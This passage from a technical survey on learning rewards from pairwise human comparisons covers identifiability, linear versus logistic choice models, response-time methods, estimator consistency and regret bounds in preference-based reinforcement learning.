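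*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that for the logistic link the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. If a chain of comparisons connects all the options and the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, some set of utilities reproduces every probability, and it is unique up to an added constant. The idea behind the proof, which also works for any strictly increasing link, is to set one option's utility to zero and find each of the others by adding utility differences along a path of comparisons. When the differences sum to zero around every cycle, all paths to an option give the same total.

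A dataset can pass the logistic test without reflecting human judgement. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley–Terry model holds automatically if the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. Suppose a strong model writes answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a weak model writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A developer always labels the strong model's answer as the winner, without anyone judging the answers. Among pairs that contain A and B, the odds that A is the winner are (0.6 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.2) = 3. The odds for B over C are 5, and the odds for A over C are 15, which is 3 × 5, as the logistic link requires.

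Failing the test is also ambiguous, because the link might be wrong or people might pay more attention to some pairs than to others. Suppose A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and every pair follows a logistic link. Let β be 0.5 for B against C, perhaps because the flaw in C is hard to spot, and 1 for the other two pairs. The log-odds around the cycle then sum to 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, whereas they would sum to 0 if β were the same for every pair. Xing applies the test to human votes on chatbot answers and finds sums further from 0 than sampling noise would explain.

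Xing also shows that if a learner allows a different sensitivity for each pair, any utilities that agree with the majority choice in every pair will fit. With shares of 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.845 for A over C, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit with β = 0.85 for every pair. Utilities of 10, 1 and 0 fit equally well if β is 0.09, 0.85 and 0.17 respectively. If each pair can also have its own bias towards one option, any utilities at all will fit. A 55 per cent win rate may therefore mean that two answers are nearly equal, or that one has a serious error that few annotators notice.

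### When many options identify both utility and link

Suppose again that all pairs share one link, but the learner knows only that it increases and satisfies F(−Δ) = 1 − F(Δ). The learner can still compare utility gaps, since a larger share means a larger gap. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, B's utility must be closer to C's than to A's. If A's utility is set to 1 and C's to 0, B's can be anywhere between 0 and 1/2.

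Equal shares are more informative, because if A beats B as often as B beats C, B's utility is exactly halfway between those of A and C, whatever the link. Davidson and Marschak call B a stochastic midpoint. With enough options to choose from, a researcher could build a utility scale without assuming a link by finding the midpoint of A and C, then the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. Plotting win rates against the resulting utility gaps would then reveal the link. For example, if the midpoint B beats C 70% of the time, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, and the linear link predicts 90%.

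In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that such a scale exists under three conditions, which Davidson and Marschak set out:

- The options have no gaps. If one option beats a given rival 60 per cent of the time and another beats it 80 per cent of the time, some option has each win rate in between.
- The probability that A beats C varies continuously with the probabilities for A against B and B against C.
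- If a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then a beats c at least as often as b beats d.

The third condition, called the quadruple condition, follows from rearranging u_a − u_b ≥ u_c − u_d into u_a − u_c ≥ u_b − u_d. It can be tested without assuming a particular link. When all three conditions hold, there are utilities whose differences rank the pairs in the same order as the choice probabilities, and these utilities are unique up to scale and shift.

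To see why they are unique, suppose that two explanations fit every frequency, one with utilities u and link F and the other with utilities v and link G. Then G(v_a − v_b) = F(u_a − u_b) for every pair. It follows that v_a − v_b = m(u_a − u_b), where m is the increasing function G⁻¹(F(·)). Take three options with u_a − u_b = s and u_b − u_c = t. The differences in v must add up as well, so

m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t).

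This is Cauchy's functional equation. If there are options for every s and t in some range around zero, it forces m to be a straight line through the origin:

1. Setting t = s gives m(2s) = 2m(s), and repeating the step gives m(ns) = n·m(s) for any whole number n.
2. Replacing s with s/n gives m(s/n) = m(s)/n, so m(qs) = q·m(s) for every fraction q.
3. Since m is increasing and lies on a line at every fraction, it lies on that line everywhere. So m(s) = as for some a > 0.

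Therefore v = au + b and G(as) = F(s). The data identify utilities up to scale and shift, and the link up to a matching rescaling of its input. Rescaling cannot turn a straight line into an S-curve, so the linear and logistic links cannot both fit. In practice, telling them apart requires some pairs in which one option is chosen much more often than the other, because the two curves are almost identical near zero.

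*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the argument to chatbots and bases learning methods on it that leave the link unspecified. The theorem concerns a set of candidate scoring functions, each of which assigns a number to every answer. For each candidate, take any score difference s within its range and any sufficiently small difference t for which s + t is also in range. The data must cover some prompt with three answers whose scores differ by s and t, and annotators must compare all three pairs. Small values of t are enough because a large difference is the sum of many small ones. If a candidate can then reproduce the choice probabilities with some increasing link, the true score equals the candidate's score times a constant shared by all prompts, plus a constant for each prompt.

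The three answers can come from a different prompt for each s and t, so no single prompt needs infinitely many answers. Pooling prompts in this way is also why one scale factor a applies to all of them. It assumes that every prompt has the same link, which would be false if annotators were much less reliable on mathematics than on poetry.

### Few options and gaps in the data

If each prompt has only two possible answers, there are no triples, so Cauchy's equation never arises. As Kallus notes, we then know only that m(−s) = −m(s), and every increasing function with that symmetry fits the data equally well.

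A small set of options usually leaves a range of possible utilities, as it did for B above. Davidson and Marschak discuss an exception, in which the options are equally spaced and each beats the next one down at the same rate. Eleven such options have utilities of 0 to 10, up to scale and shift, whatever the link. The data then determine the link's value at each whole-number gap from 1 to 10, but between those points the link could follow any increasing curve.

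When utilities fall into widely separated groups, choice frequencies can leave the distance between the groups undetermined. Suppose every video of a robot shows either a fall, with a utility between 0 and 1, or a successful run, with a utility between 5 and 6. Differences within a group are at most 1, and differences between groups are at least 4, so the data contain no differences between 1 and 4. Cauchy's equation fixes the distances within each group, on a common scale, but not the distance between the groups. Raising or lowering the utilities of all the successful runs by the same amount fits the data just as well, as long as every difference between groups stays larger than every difference within one. The unknown link can compensate by rising faster or more slowly over the differences that never occur. To determine the distance, the learner would need videos of mediocre runs or a known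 link.

### What returns leave open about single steps

So far, each utility has applied to a whole option. Reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for each step of a trajectory, and a learner that knows every utility difference exactly may still be unable to determine those rewards from the returns.

Let r(k) be the reward for a step of type k, meaning a particular action in a particular state, and let n₁(k) and n₂(k) count how often it occurs in two trajectories. The difference in return is

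Δ = Σₖ (n₁(k) − n₂(k)) r(k).

Each comparison gives one equation in the rewards. Adding an amount w(k) to each reward cannot be detected from the data if Σₖ (n₁(k) − n₂(k)) w(k) = 0 for every pair compared.

Comparisons cannot separate the rewards for two types of step that always occur together. For example, if a delivery robot drops off every parcel it picks up, the comparisons can determine the total reward for a pick-up and a drop-off, but not how to divide it. If the total is 1, the rewards could be 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, or 6 and −5. An agent trained on the last pair would collect parcels and keep them. A learner that penalises large rewards would settle on 0.5 each, but that split would come from the penalty, and the agent would still earn something for collecting parcels it never delivered. Clips in which the robot picks up a parcel and fails to deliver it would resolve the ambiguity,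 but more clips of complete deliveries would not.

Comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, because it shifts both returns by the same amount and leaves Δ unchanged. The constant can matter a great deal when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. If a robot's episode ends when it reaches a goal, a reward of −0.1 per step encourages it to get there quickly, while a reward of 0.9 per step encourages it to delay. Comparisons between trajectories of different lengths can distinguish these rewards, provided the learner correctly models how noise changes with length.

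Different rewards can also produce the same choice frequencies when the trajectories being compared share their first and last states. If each state has an arbitrary number h(state), and we add h(next state) − h(current state) to the reward at each step, the additions over a trajectory sum to h(last state) − h(first state). This sum is the same for two trajectories that share those states, so Δ doesn't change. If every possible trajectory in a task shares them, all returns shift equally and the best behavior stays the same. Short clips cut from the middle of longer runs usually don't share their first and last states, so comparing them can reveal the extra terms.

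The linear and logistic links share all these ambiguities, which concern how rewards add up to Δ and not how Δ becomes a probability.

### What choices reveal without a noise assumption

Every link considered here assumes that the noise difference is symmetric around zero and has the same distribution for every pair. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) drops these assumptions. If we know only that the noise averages zero, choice frequencies do not even reveal which of two options has the higher utility.

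The 2018 working paper by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gives an example in which a person more often chooses the option with the lower average utility. The person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20, and their attitude to risk varies from day to day. On 60 per cent of days they take the safe option, which they then prefer by at most 0.83 units of utility. On the other days they prefer the lottery by up to 2.31 units. Averaged over all days, the lottery's utility is higher by about 0.05. A learner that assumed symmetric noise would wrongly infer from the choice frequencies that the safe option had the higher average utility.

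If the noise is symmetric for each pair, this cannot happen, because the option that wins more often must have the higher utility. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the learner can rank two options that nobody has compared. For example, if x beats z more often than y does, then x has higher utility than y.

Response times can replace some of these assumptions. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that decision time falls as the momentary utility difference grows, without assuming a particular curve. They prove that x has at least as high a utility as y if, within every time limit, the person chooses x at least as often as y. In the lottery example, fast choices mostly favour the lottery and slower ones favour the safe option, so neither option meets the criterion. The method therefore does not identify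 a preference in this case, where assuming symmetric noise would give the wrong answer. When the noise is symmetric, as it is with a linear, probit or logistic link, the criterion always finds the correct preference.

If the noise is also the same for every pair, response times can even settle the three-option example without specifying the link. Suppose again that A beats B and B beats C 70 per cent of the time each. The calculation has two steps:

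1. In the trials of B against C, find the deadline by which half of all trials have ended in a choice of B.
2. In the trials of A against B, find the share of all trials that end in a choice of B before that deadline. This share equals the probability that C beats A.

The method works because the deadline corresponds to a momentary difference equal to B's average advantage over C. Early choices of B over A occur on trials when B's momentary advantage over A exceeds that amount. Their share would be 15.5 per cent under a logistic link and 10 per cent under a linear link.

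A specific model of response times gives more. Take the drift-diffusion model, with drift vΔ and threshold θ, and code a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. Then:

average choice ÷ average response time = vΔ/θ

The ratio is proportional to Δ, so the learner does not need to invert an S-curve. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same model to get a signal that is linear in the parameters of a chatbot user's reward.

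Response times are most useful for large utility differences, where choices are least informative. With β = 1, differences of 6 and 12 produce errors about once in 400 and once in 160,000 comparisons, so a few hundred choices could hardly distinguish them. The drift-diffusion model implies that decisions take half as long on average when the difference is 12 as when it is 6, which could be detected with far fewer comparisons.

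The weakness of this approach is that response times depend on more than preference. Long answers take longer to read, and an annotator may pause for reasons unrelated to the task. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their main criterion still works when response times contain extra randomness, if it comes from an independent source, but reading time can differ systematically between pairs. Two reward-learning methods have weaker requirements for the timing data. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) still uses a drift-diffusion model, but with a loss function designed so that small errors in estimating response times do not bias the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength, without estimating their full distribution.

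## How is each model fitted, and when does the estimate converge to the truth?

If people choose according to the assumed link, each link has a simple consistent estimator, meaning one whose error shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate. Least squares is consistent for the linear link as long as no utility difference passes the cut-off, and maximum likelihood, which picks the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, is consistent for the logistic link. The links differ in what can go wrong with limited data and in which comparisons are most useful to a learner.

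### Least squares for the linear link

Let y be 1 if the first option wins and 0 if it loses. The average of y is the choice probability, so under the linear link

E[y − 1/2] = cΔ.

Subtracting one half from a label therefore gives an unbiased but very noisy measurement of cΔ. If one clip is better by 1 unit (Δ = 1) and c = 1/4, the shifted label is +1/2 with probability 3/4 and −1/2 with probability 1/4, so its mean is 1/4.

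For trajectories, the difference in return is Δ = r·x, where r lists the rewards for each type of step and x the differences in how often they occur. Regressing the shifted labels on cx gives the least-squares estimate

r̂ = (1/c)(Σ xxᵀ)⁻¹ Σ x(y − 1/2) = r + (1/c)(Σ xxᵀ)⁻¹ Σ xη,

where η = y − 1/2 − cΔ is the noise in a label. Since η averages zero for every pair, the last term vanishes as data grow, provided the comparisons keep covering every direction of x. The variance of η is p(1 − p), which differs between pairs. Ordinary least squares ignores this, so it is less precise than a weighted regression, but it is still consistent.

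Ridge regression adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix, which pulls the estimated rewards towards zero. This effect shrinks as data accumulate, so ridge regression is also consistent, except in directions that the comparisons never cover, as with the robot's pick-ups and drop-offs described earlier.

### What clipping breaks

The average label stays at 1/2 beyond the cut-off and no longer equals cΔ. Suppose A, B and C have utilities 3, 1 and 0, and c = 1/4. A always beats B and C, so the regression treats both gaps as 2, although the gap between A and C is 3. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the estimated gap between A and C converges to 2.33. The estimated gap between B and C converges to 0.67, although the true gap is 1 and well within the valid range. More data will not remove these errors, because they come from clipping the label for A and C. The learner could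 use the clipped curve in the squared loss, but that loss is not convex and has zero gradient on the flat parts of the curve.

Maximum likelihood has a different weakness under the linear link. Let Δᵢ be the winner's utility minus the loser's in comparison i. The likelihood is the product of the terms 1/2 + cΔᵢ, each cut off at 0 and 1. If a candidate set of utilities places any winner below the loser by 1/(2c) or more, the term for that comparison is zero, and so is the whole product. Those utilities then cannot be the maximum likelihood estimate, however well they fit the other comparisons.

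For example, suppose A beats B in 875 of 1,000 comparisons, and B beats C equally often. With c = 1/4, the estimated gap between A and C is 3. If A and C are then compared once, and C wins because someone presses the wrong key, the likelihood is zero unless the gap is below 2, so the estimate drops from 3 to about 1.99. Least squares on the same 2,001 answers gives 2.99. Allowing for a small share of random answers keeps the likelihood above zero and removes most of this sensitivity to single mistakes.

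### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller and colleagues built a reinforcement learning algorithm on this regression in 2019 and called it Dueling Posterior Sampling. The agent knows neither the rewards nor how its actions change the state of its environment. In each round it does the following:

1. It draws two possible reward vectors and two possible models of the environment from its current posterior distributions.
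2. It computes the best policy for each draw.
3. It runs each policy for h steps, and the user chooses between the two trajectories.
4. It updates its beliefs about the rewards and the environment.

The random draws make the agent explore. While it knows little, the draws vary widely, so the two policies do too. As it learns, both policies converge to the best one.

The features x are differences in visit counts for the SA state–action pairs, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With c = 1 and labels y coded as +1/2 or −1/2, the reward estimate is the ridge formula

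r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yx, with M = λI + Σ xxᵀ.

The reward draws come from a normal distribution centred on r̂ with covariance proportional to M⁻¹, so they vary most in the directions that past comparisons have covered least.

The proof uses the linear link in two places. First, the link gives the label noise a mean of zero around r·x, so a standard theorem on linear regression can place the true rewards in a shrinking region around r̂. Second, the proof uses the labels to measure regret, the utility lost by not following the best policy. Under the linear link, the difference between the expected labels of the best policy and the chosen one equals this loss. Under a logistic link, a policy could lose several units of utility against a weak opponent while its expected label barely changed.

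The regret bound compares regret with information. Novoseller and colleagues take the squared expected regret of one policy in a round and divide it by the information the round provides about which policy is best. They show that this ratio is eventually at most SA/2. The total information cannot exceed the entropy of the best policy, which is at most Sh log A because there are at most A^(Sh) deterministic policies. Over N rounds, in which each policy takes T = Nh steps, the regret of one policy therefore grows no faster than

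√(SA/2 × Sh log A × N) = S√(AT log A / 2).

Adding the two policies gives the rate S√(2AT log A). Regret per step falls towards zero because total regret grows only with the square root of T.

The result is asymptotic, and its constants are large for practical use. With six states and two actions, the rate is about 10√T. The assumed link limits return differences to 1/2, so two policies together can lose at most 1 unit per round. With 50-step trajectories, the rate falls below that trivial limit only after about 5,000 rounds.

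In simulations that went beyond their theory, Novoseller and colleagues tested a six-state task called RiverSwim, random environments with ten states and five actions, and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Simulated users compared total rewards, with either linear noise or one of four levels of logistic noise. The linear slope was low enough to keep the preference probability between 0 and 1 for every possible difference in total reward, which made users with linear noise less reliable than those with logistic noise.

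Over 100 runs per setting, the algorithm clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with one that used the numerical rewards. In RiverSwim, most versions did best with slightly noisy logistic users, because nearly noiseless answers made it harder for the algorithm to abandon an easily found but inferior strategy. Versions that replaced linear regression with Gaussian processes, which share information between similar states, often performed best. The proof does not cover those versions or the runs that fitted a straight line to logistic choices.

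Novoseller and colleagues left nonlinear links to future work, and later theory covers them. A common approach is to find the link's smallest slope, m, over the possible utility differences. The error in Δ is then at most the error in the choice probability divided by m. For the linear link, m equals c, but for a curved link it can be tiny. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reviews several such results for dueling bandits. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists guarantees for reinforcement learning from preferences that extend to infinitely many states.

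### Maximum likelihood for the logistic link

For the logistic link, the standard loss is the negative log-likelihood,

L = Σ log(1 + exp(−βΔᵢ)),

where Δᵢ is again the winner's utility minus the loser's. Its second derivative with respect to Δᵢ is β²p(1 − p), which is always positive, so the loss is convex in the utilities. It is also convex in the rewards when returns are sums of rewards, so a fitting algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A reward model built from a neural network loses this property, because its scores are not linear in its weights.

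Setting the gradient to zero gives

Σ x(y − F(Δ̂)) = 0.

Least squares under an unclipped linear link satisfies the same equation, with the linear F. If each option has its own utility, the equation requires every option's expected number of wins to match its observed number. Suppose each pair is compared 10 times, and A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times, and A beats C 8 times. Both fits must then give A 15 expected wins, B 10 and C 5. The logistic fit gives these three pairs win probabilities of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82, and the linear fit gives 0.67, 0.67 and 0.83.

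Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the logistic loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities. This divergence is zero only when the two agree, so if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward model can represent the true scores, minimising the loss recovers the true probability for every pair that people compare. The log-odds of these probabilities are the utility differences.

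Estimates can converge without many comparisons of each pair. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) studies leagues in which each pair of teams plays only a few games. Extending a 1999 result by Simons and Yao, Yan proves that the estimates converge as the number of teams grows, because each team meets more opponents. The model includes terms for outside influences such as home advantage. In a simulation with a strong home advantage, leaving out that term produced an error that did not shrink as teams were added. A similar error could arise if annotators favour whichever answer they see first.

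### When one option always wins

A finite logistic estimate does not always exist. If one wine wins all 20 of its comparisons with another, every increase in Δ raises the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum. Gradient ascent will keep raising the estimate ever more slowly, and the reported value will depend on when it stops. This can easily happen even when the logistic link is correct. At Δ = 4 and β = 1, the better wine wins 20 comparisons in a row about 70 per cent of the time. With 250 comparisons, it wins them all only about 1 per cent of the time.

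Ford's condition covers any number of options and can be stated using a graph with an arrow from each winner to each option it has beaten. The estimate is finite, and unique up to an added constant, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every option to every other. If no path leads from one group of options to another, nothing in the first group has beaten anything in the second. Raising every utility in the second group by the same amount then never lowers the likelihood, so no unique finite maximum exists. A single win by an option in the first group over one in the second can supply the missing path.

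When options share features, the win graph is no longer the right test. The fit fails instead if some change in the rewards would favour the winner in at least one comparison and the loser in none. Statisticians call this separation. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, list four common remedies:

- Restrict the rewards to a bounded set, whose size someone must choose in advance.
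- Add a ridge penalty on large rewards.
- Apply Firth's correction, which keeps the estimate finite but generally makes the loss non-convex.
- Start from a Bayesian prior.

Each remedy gives a finite estimate, but the data do not determine its value. With β = 1 and a penalty of (λ/2)Δ², 20 straight wins give an estimate of 2.1 for λ = 1, 3.9 for λ = 0.1 and 5.8 for λ = 0.01. As Li and Xu point out, the size of the estimate in a separated direction depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. A developer should therefore check whether the losing option ever won before interpreting a large fitted gap.

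For any fixed set of questions, Li and Xu derive a sample size above which a finite, unique estimate exists with high probability without the penalty. With somewhat more data, the estimate's error matches the best achievable rate up to constants and logarithmic factors. Their required sample size depends on how difficulty is spread across all directions, whereas some earlier results set it by the hardest direction to estimate.

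Their analysis also separates random error from a systematic bias that shrinks as data grow. For a single pair compared n times, the estimated log-odds exceed the true value by about (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)) on average, excluding the rare samples with no finite estimate. For p = 0.9 and n = 100, this bias is 0.04, compared with a standard error of 0.33. The corresponding linear estimate, (observed share − 1/2)/c, is unbiased at any sample size.

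### How much does one comparison reveal?

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a quantity. After n comparisons of one pair, the standard error of Δ is about 1/√(nI), where I is the Fisher information in one comparison.

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to Δ is F′/p when the first option wins and −F′/(1 − p) when it loses. Information is the average of the squared derivative:

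I = p(F′/p)² + (1 − p)(F′/(1 − p))² = (F′)²/(p(1 − p)).

The slope F′ is c under the linear link and βp(1 − p) under the logistic link, so

- Linear: I = c²/(p(1 − p))
- Logistic: I = β²p(1 − p)

The two formulas imply that a close pair is least informative under the linear link and most informative under the logistic link. The table shows how many comparisons of one pair are needed for a standard error of 0.1 in Δ, with c = 1/4 and β = 1.

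| Better option wins | Linear | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 400 |
| 75% | 300 | 533 |
| 90% | 144 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 16 | 10,101 |

Observed win rates vary least near 0 and 1. Under the linear link, a given error in the win rate always produces the same error in Δ, so estimates of Δ are also most precise there. Under the logistic link, the curve flattens faster than the variation in win rates shrinks, so small errors in a high win rate become large errors in Δ. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* uses this flattening in its proofs, which rely on the curve's slope, p(1 − p), falling steadily as Δ moves away from zero.

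That 2026 paper applies the logistic link to pairs of trajectories, so its weights fall as the difference in return grows.

The results in the linear column depend on the link being linear all the way to the cut-off. Ordinary least squares gives every comparison equal weight, so when the data include many different pairs, it doesn't use some of the extra information in the lopsided pairs.

For the logistic link, the best pair to compare depends on the goal. Close pairs minimise the absolute error in Δ, but an error of 0.1 matters more for a gap of 0.2 than for a gap of 4. To minimise the error as a percentage of Δ, the learner should maximise Δ²p(1 − p). The maximum is at Δ ≈ 2.4, where the better option wins about 92 per cent of the time. When one option is much better than the other, a few comparisons usually show which it is, even if measuring the gap would take thousands. Pukdee and colleagues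 conclude that scores with large margins are easier to learn, which fits the case of a learner that mainly needs the right order.

When the aim is to learn rewards under the logistic link, a useful pair of trajectories has similar returns from different steps. Similar returns alone are not enough, because the information about the whole reward vector is I·xxᵀ, which is zero if the two trajectories contain the same steps.

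### Why logistic guarantees can grow exponentially with the reward range

The slope of the logistic link at a large difference R is about βexp(−βR). With β = 1, differences of 9 and 10 give winning probabilities of 0.99988 and 0.99995, so an error of less than 0.01 percentage points in the probability can correspond to an error of a whole unit in utility. If a proof bounds the error in probability and then divides by the smallest slope, the resulting bound on the error in utility includes a factor of about exp(R).

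Ben Yahmed and colleagues call this factor κ. If utilities lie between −5 and 5, differences can reach 10 and κ exceeds 22,000. Earlier regret bounds for dueling bandits with d features grew as κd√T, where T is the number of comparisons. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar factor in the theoretical uncertainty range for its reward estimates. Its working algorithm avoids computing the factor by replacing that range with one scaled to past comparisons.

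The factor is much larger for long trajectories, because rewards add up over the steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee for a fixed dataset of trajectory comparisons, whose constants depend on the link's smallest slope over returns from 0 to H. If H is 50 and β is 1, the inverse of that slope is about 5 × 10²¹, so a bound that multiplies by it has no practical use.

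The linear link has no exponential factor, but its slope can be at most 1/(2R) if it is to avoid clipping over a range R. At that slope, the information in a close comparison is 1/R², so the number of comparisons needed for a given precision grows with R². A lower slope describes people who make more mistakes on close pairs. The learner cannot choose how reliable people are, so the lack of an exponential factor is not a reason to assume the linear link.

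### Avoiding the exponential factor

A learner that must measure a very large utility gap does need exponentially many comparisons, but finding the best option rarely requires measuring one. Suppose three answers have utilities of 10, 8 and 0. Against the worst answer, the best loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second-best about once in 3,000, so comparing both with the worst is a very slow way to tell them apart. Comparing them directly is much faster, because the best beats the second-best 88 per cent of the time.

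*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) turns this example into a lower bound for a method that always compares the current policy's answer with one from a fixed reference policy. If the reference policy nearly always gives the worst answer, the method can remain measurably suboptimal for a number of rounds exponential in the reward range. The choice of comparisons causes this failure, so a sharper proof could not remove it.

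Chen and colleagues avoid the problem with an algorithm that trains a policy to win against a fixed opponent, makes that policy the next opponent, and repeats this about R times, where R is the reward range. Each stage can improve the policy by a constant amount, even against a weak opponent. Once the opponent is good enough for differences to stay below 1, an error in the winning probability leads to a utility error at most 20R times as large, with no exponential factor.

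The resulting number of comparisons grows as R⁷, which answered an open question about whether any polynomial bound was possible. The main proof assumes that choice probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the pair, though Chen and colleagues also extend the result to more general models. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is larger than exp(R) until R reaches about 21, so the theorem matters most for very wide ranges.

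Chen and colleagues also tested the idea on a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model as the judge. After three rounds of training on comparisons between two answers from the current model, the chatbot beat its original version 91 per cent of the time. When one answer in each pair came from the original version, it won 89 per cent of the time, and the distribution of its rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds. This fits the theory, since a model learns little from comparisons with an opponent it almost always beats. On held-out prompts, the full algorithm had a win rate of 73.3 per cent, slightly above the 72.4 and 73.0 per cent of two existing methods.

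Li and Yan's own method compares answers from the current policy and the one before it. For a fixed list of actions with no prompts, they prove a regret bound that is polynomial in every parameter. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the bound grows as √T and only as the 3/2 power of the reward range. With a penalty of weight b, it grows with T as T^((b+1)/(b+2)), which is very close to √T at the weights of 0.01 to 0.02 that they cite from practice.

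*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) refines the analysis by separating the range of the true differences from the range that the learner considers possible. The conversion factor is exponential only in the smaller range and linear in the larger one. If true differences are at most 1 but the learner allows for up to 10, the factor is about 125, whereas the older approach gives one on the order of 22,000. A learner can therefore consider a wide range of utilities with only a linear increase in the factor, provided the pairs it compares are close in utility.

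Ben Yahmed and colleagues obtain the strongest rate for dueling bandits. Their algorithm picks the pair with the highest combined estimated utility plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between the two options. As it learns, it increasingly compares the best option with near-equals, where the logistic link is steepest. With d features, its regret grows as

d√T + κd³,

up to constants and logarithms. The leading term matches the best possible rate and no longer contains κ, so in the long run learning from comparisons is as efficient as learning from numerical rewards. The long run can be very long, though. With d = 10 and κ = 22,000, the second term remains the larger one until T reaches trillions of comparisons. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 comparisons, the algorithm still outperformed most of the existing methods they tested, which suggests that the κ term overstates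 the cost in practice.

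## Do preferences average correctly when outcomes are random or annotators differ?

The estimators described so far treat each option's utility as fixed. In practice, a policy may produce a good trajectory on one run and a poor one on the next, and two annotators may value the same answer differently. The utility difference Δ then varies between comparisons, and an option's win rate is the average of F(Δ). Under the linear link, the win rate depends only on the average of Δ, so the option with the higher average utility wins more than half the time. Under the logistic link, the win rate also depends on how Δ is spread around its average, so the option with the higher average utility can win less than half the time.

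### Averages under each link

As long as every Δ stays within the valid range of a linear link,

E[F(Δ)] = E[1/2 + cΔ] = 1/2 + cE[Δ] = F(E[Δ]).

The logistic link flattens as Δ grows, so a large advantage raises the win rate less than proportionally. Suppose β = 1, and Δ is 0 in half of the comparisons and 4 in the other half. The win rates are 0.5 and 0.982, which average 0.741, whereas a constant Δ of 2, the same average advantage, would give 0.881. Under a linear link with c = 1/8, the average win rate is 0.75 in both cases.

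No curved link averages correctly for every spread of Δ. To average correctly for just the 50–50 mixtures of two values, a link's graph must contain the midpoint between any two of its points, and the only increasing curve with that property is a straight line.

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for tasks that never end. It gives every pair of steps a preference margin, which is positive if the first step is better, and calls a policy optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero. When the margin is the difference in reward, the optimal policies are exactly those with the highest average reward. If people compared single steps under a linear link, the win probability minus one half would equal c times the difference in reward.

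### A risky policy and a safe one

Policy A always returns 1. Policy B returns 12 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so its average return is 2.4. A person compares one trajectory from each policy. The table shows how often the person prefers B's trajectory under different links.

| Link | B returns 12 (Δ = 11) | B returns 0 (Δ = −1) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, c = 1/24 | 95.8% | 45.8% | 55.8% |
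| Logistic, β = 1 | 99.998% | 26.9% | 41.5% |
| Logistic, β = 1/6 | 86.2% | 45.8% | 53.9% |
| Linear, c = 1/4, clipped | 100% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Noiseless step | 100% | 0% | 20.0% |

With c = 1/24, the linear link covers differences of up to 12 without clipping, and B's overall win rate equals F(1.4), as it should. With the logistic link and β = 1, A wins more often. B wins almost every time it returns 12, but it would also win almost every time if it returned 7, so the extra 5 units add almost nothing to its win rate.

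The result depends on the slope of the link as well as its shape. A logistic link with β = 1/6 has the same slope at zero as the first linear link and also favours B, as does any logistic link with β below about 0.51. A linear link steep enough to clip favours A. The win rate reflects B's higher average only if the person is unreliable enough for a difference of 11 to count much more than a difference of 1. The person modelled by the first linear link is very unreliable, preferring a return of 1 to a return of 0 only 54 per cent of the time.

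*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example that needs only small differences in utility. Three answers have utilities of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. One permitted policy gives the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second answer otherwise, for an average utility of 0.73. Another always gives the third answer, for an average of 0.69. The second policy has the lower average utility but wins 50.5 per cent of comparisons against the first.

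A risky policy can also gain from this effect. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, compares a policy that scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise with one that scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. If the higher score always wins, the first policy wins 70 per cent of the time, although its average score is 0.70 and the other's is 0.85. A Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the two in the wrong order, and more data only reduces the statistical uncertainty about that order. Comparing single outcomes favours whichever policy usually does slightly better, whether it is risky or safe.

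The problem arises when the learner records only which policy won. If it also records the trajectories, it can fit a logistic model to those and average the utilities afterwards. For policies A and B, the log-odds would give differences of 11 and −1, which average to 0.2 × 11 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. To tell which policy is better, the learner only needs to know that the larger difference exceeds 4, which a few hundred straight wins would show. Another option is to ask people to compare whole batches of trajectories, as in *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), since a large batch's average return is close to the policy's.

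### Using comparisons as bandit rewards

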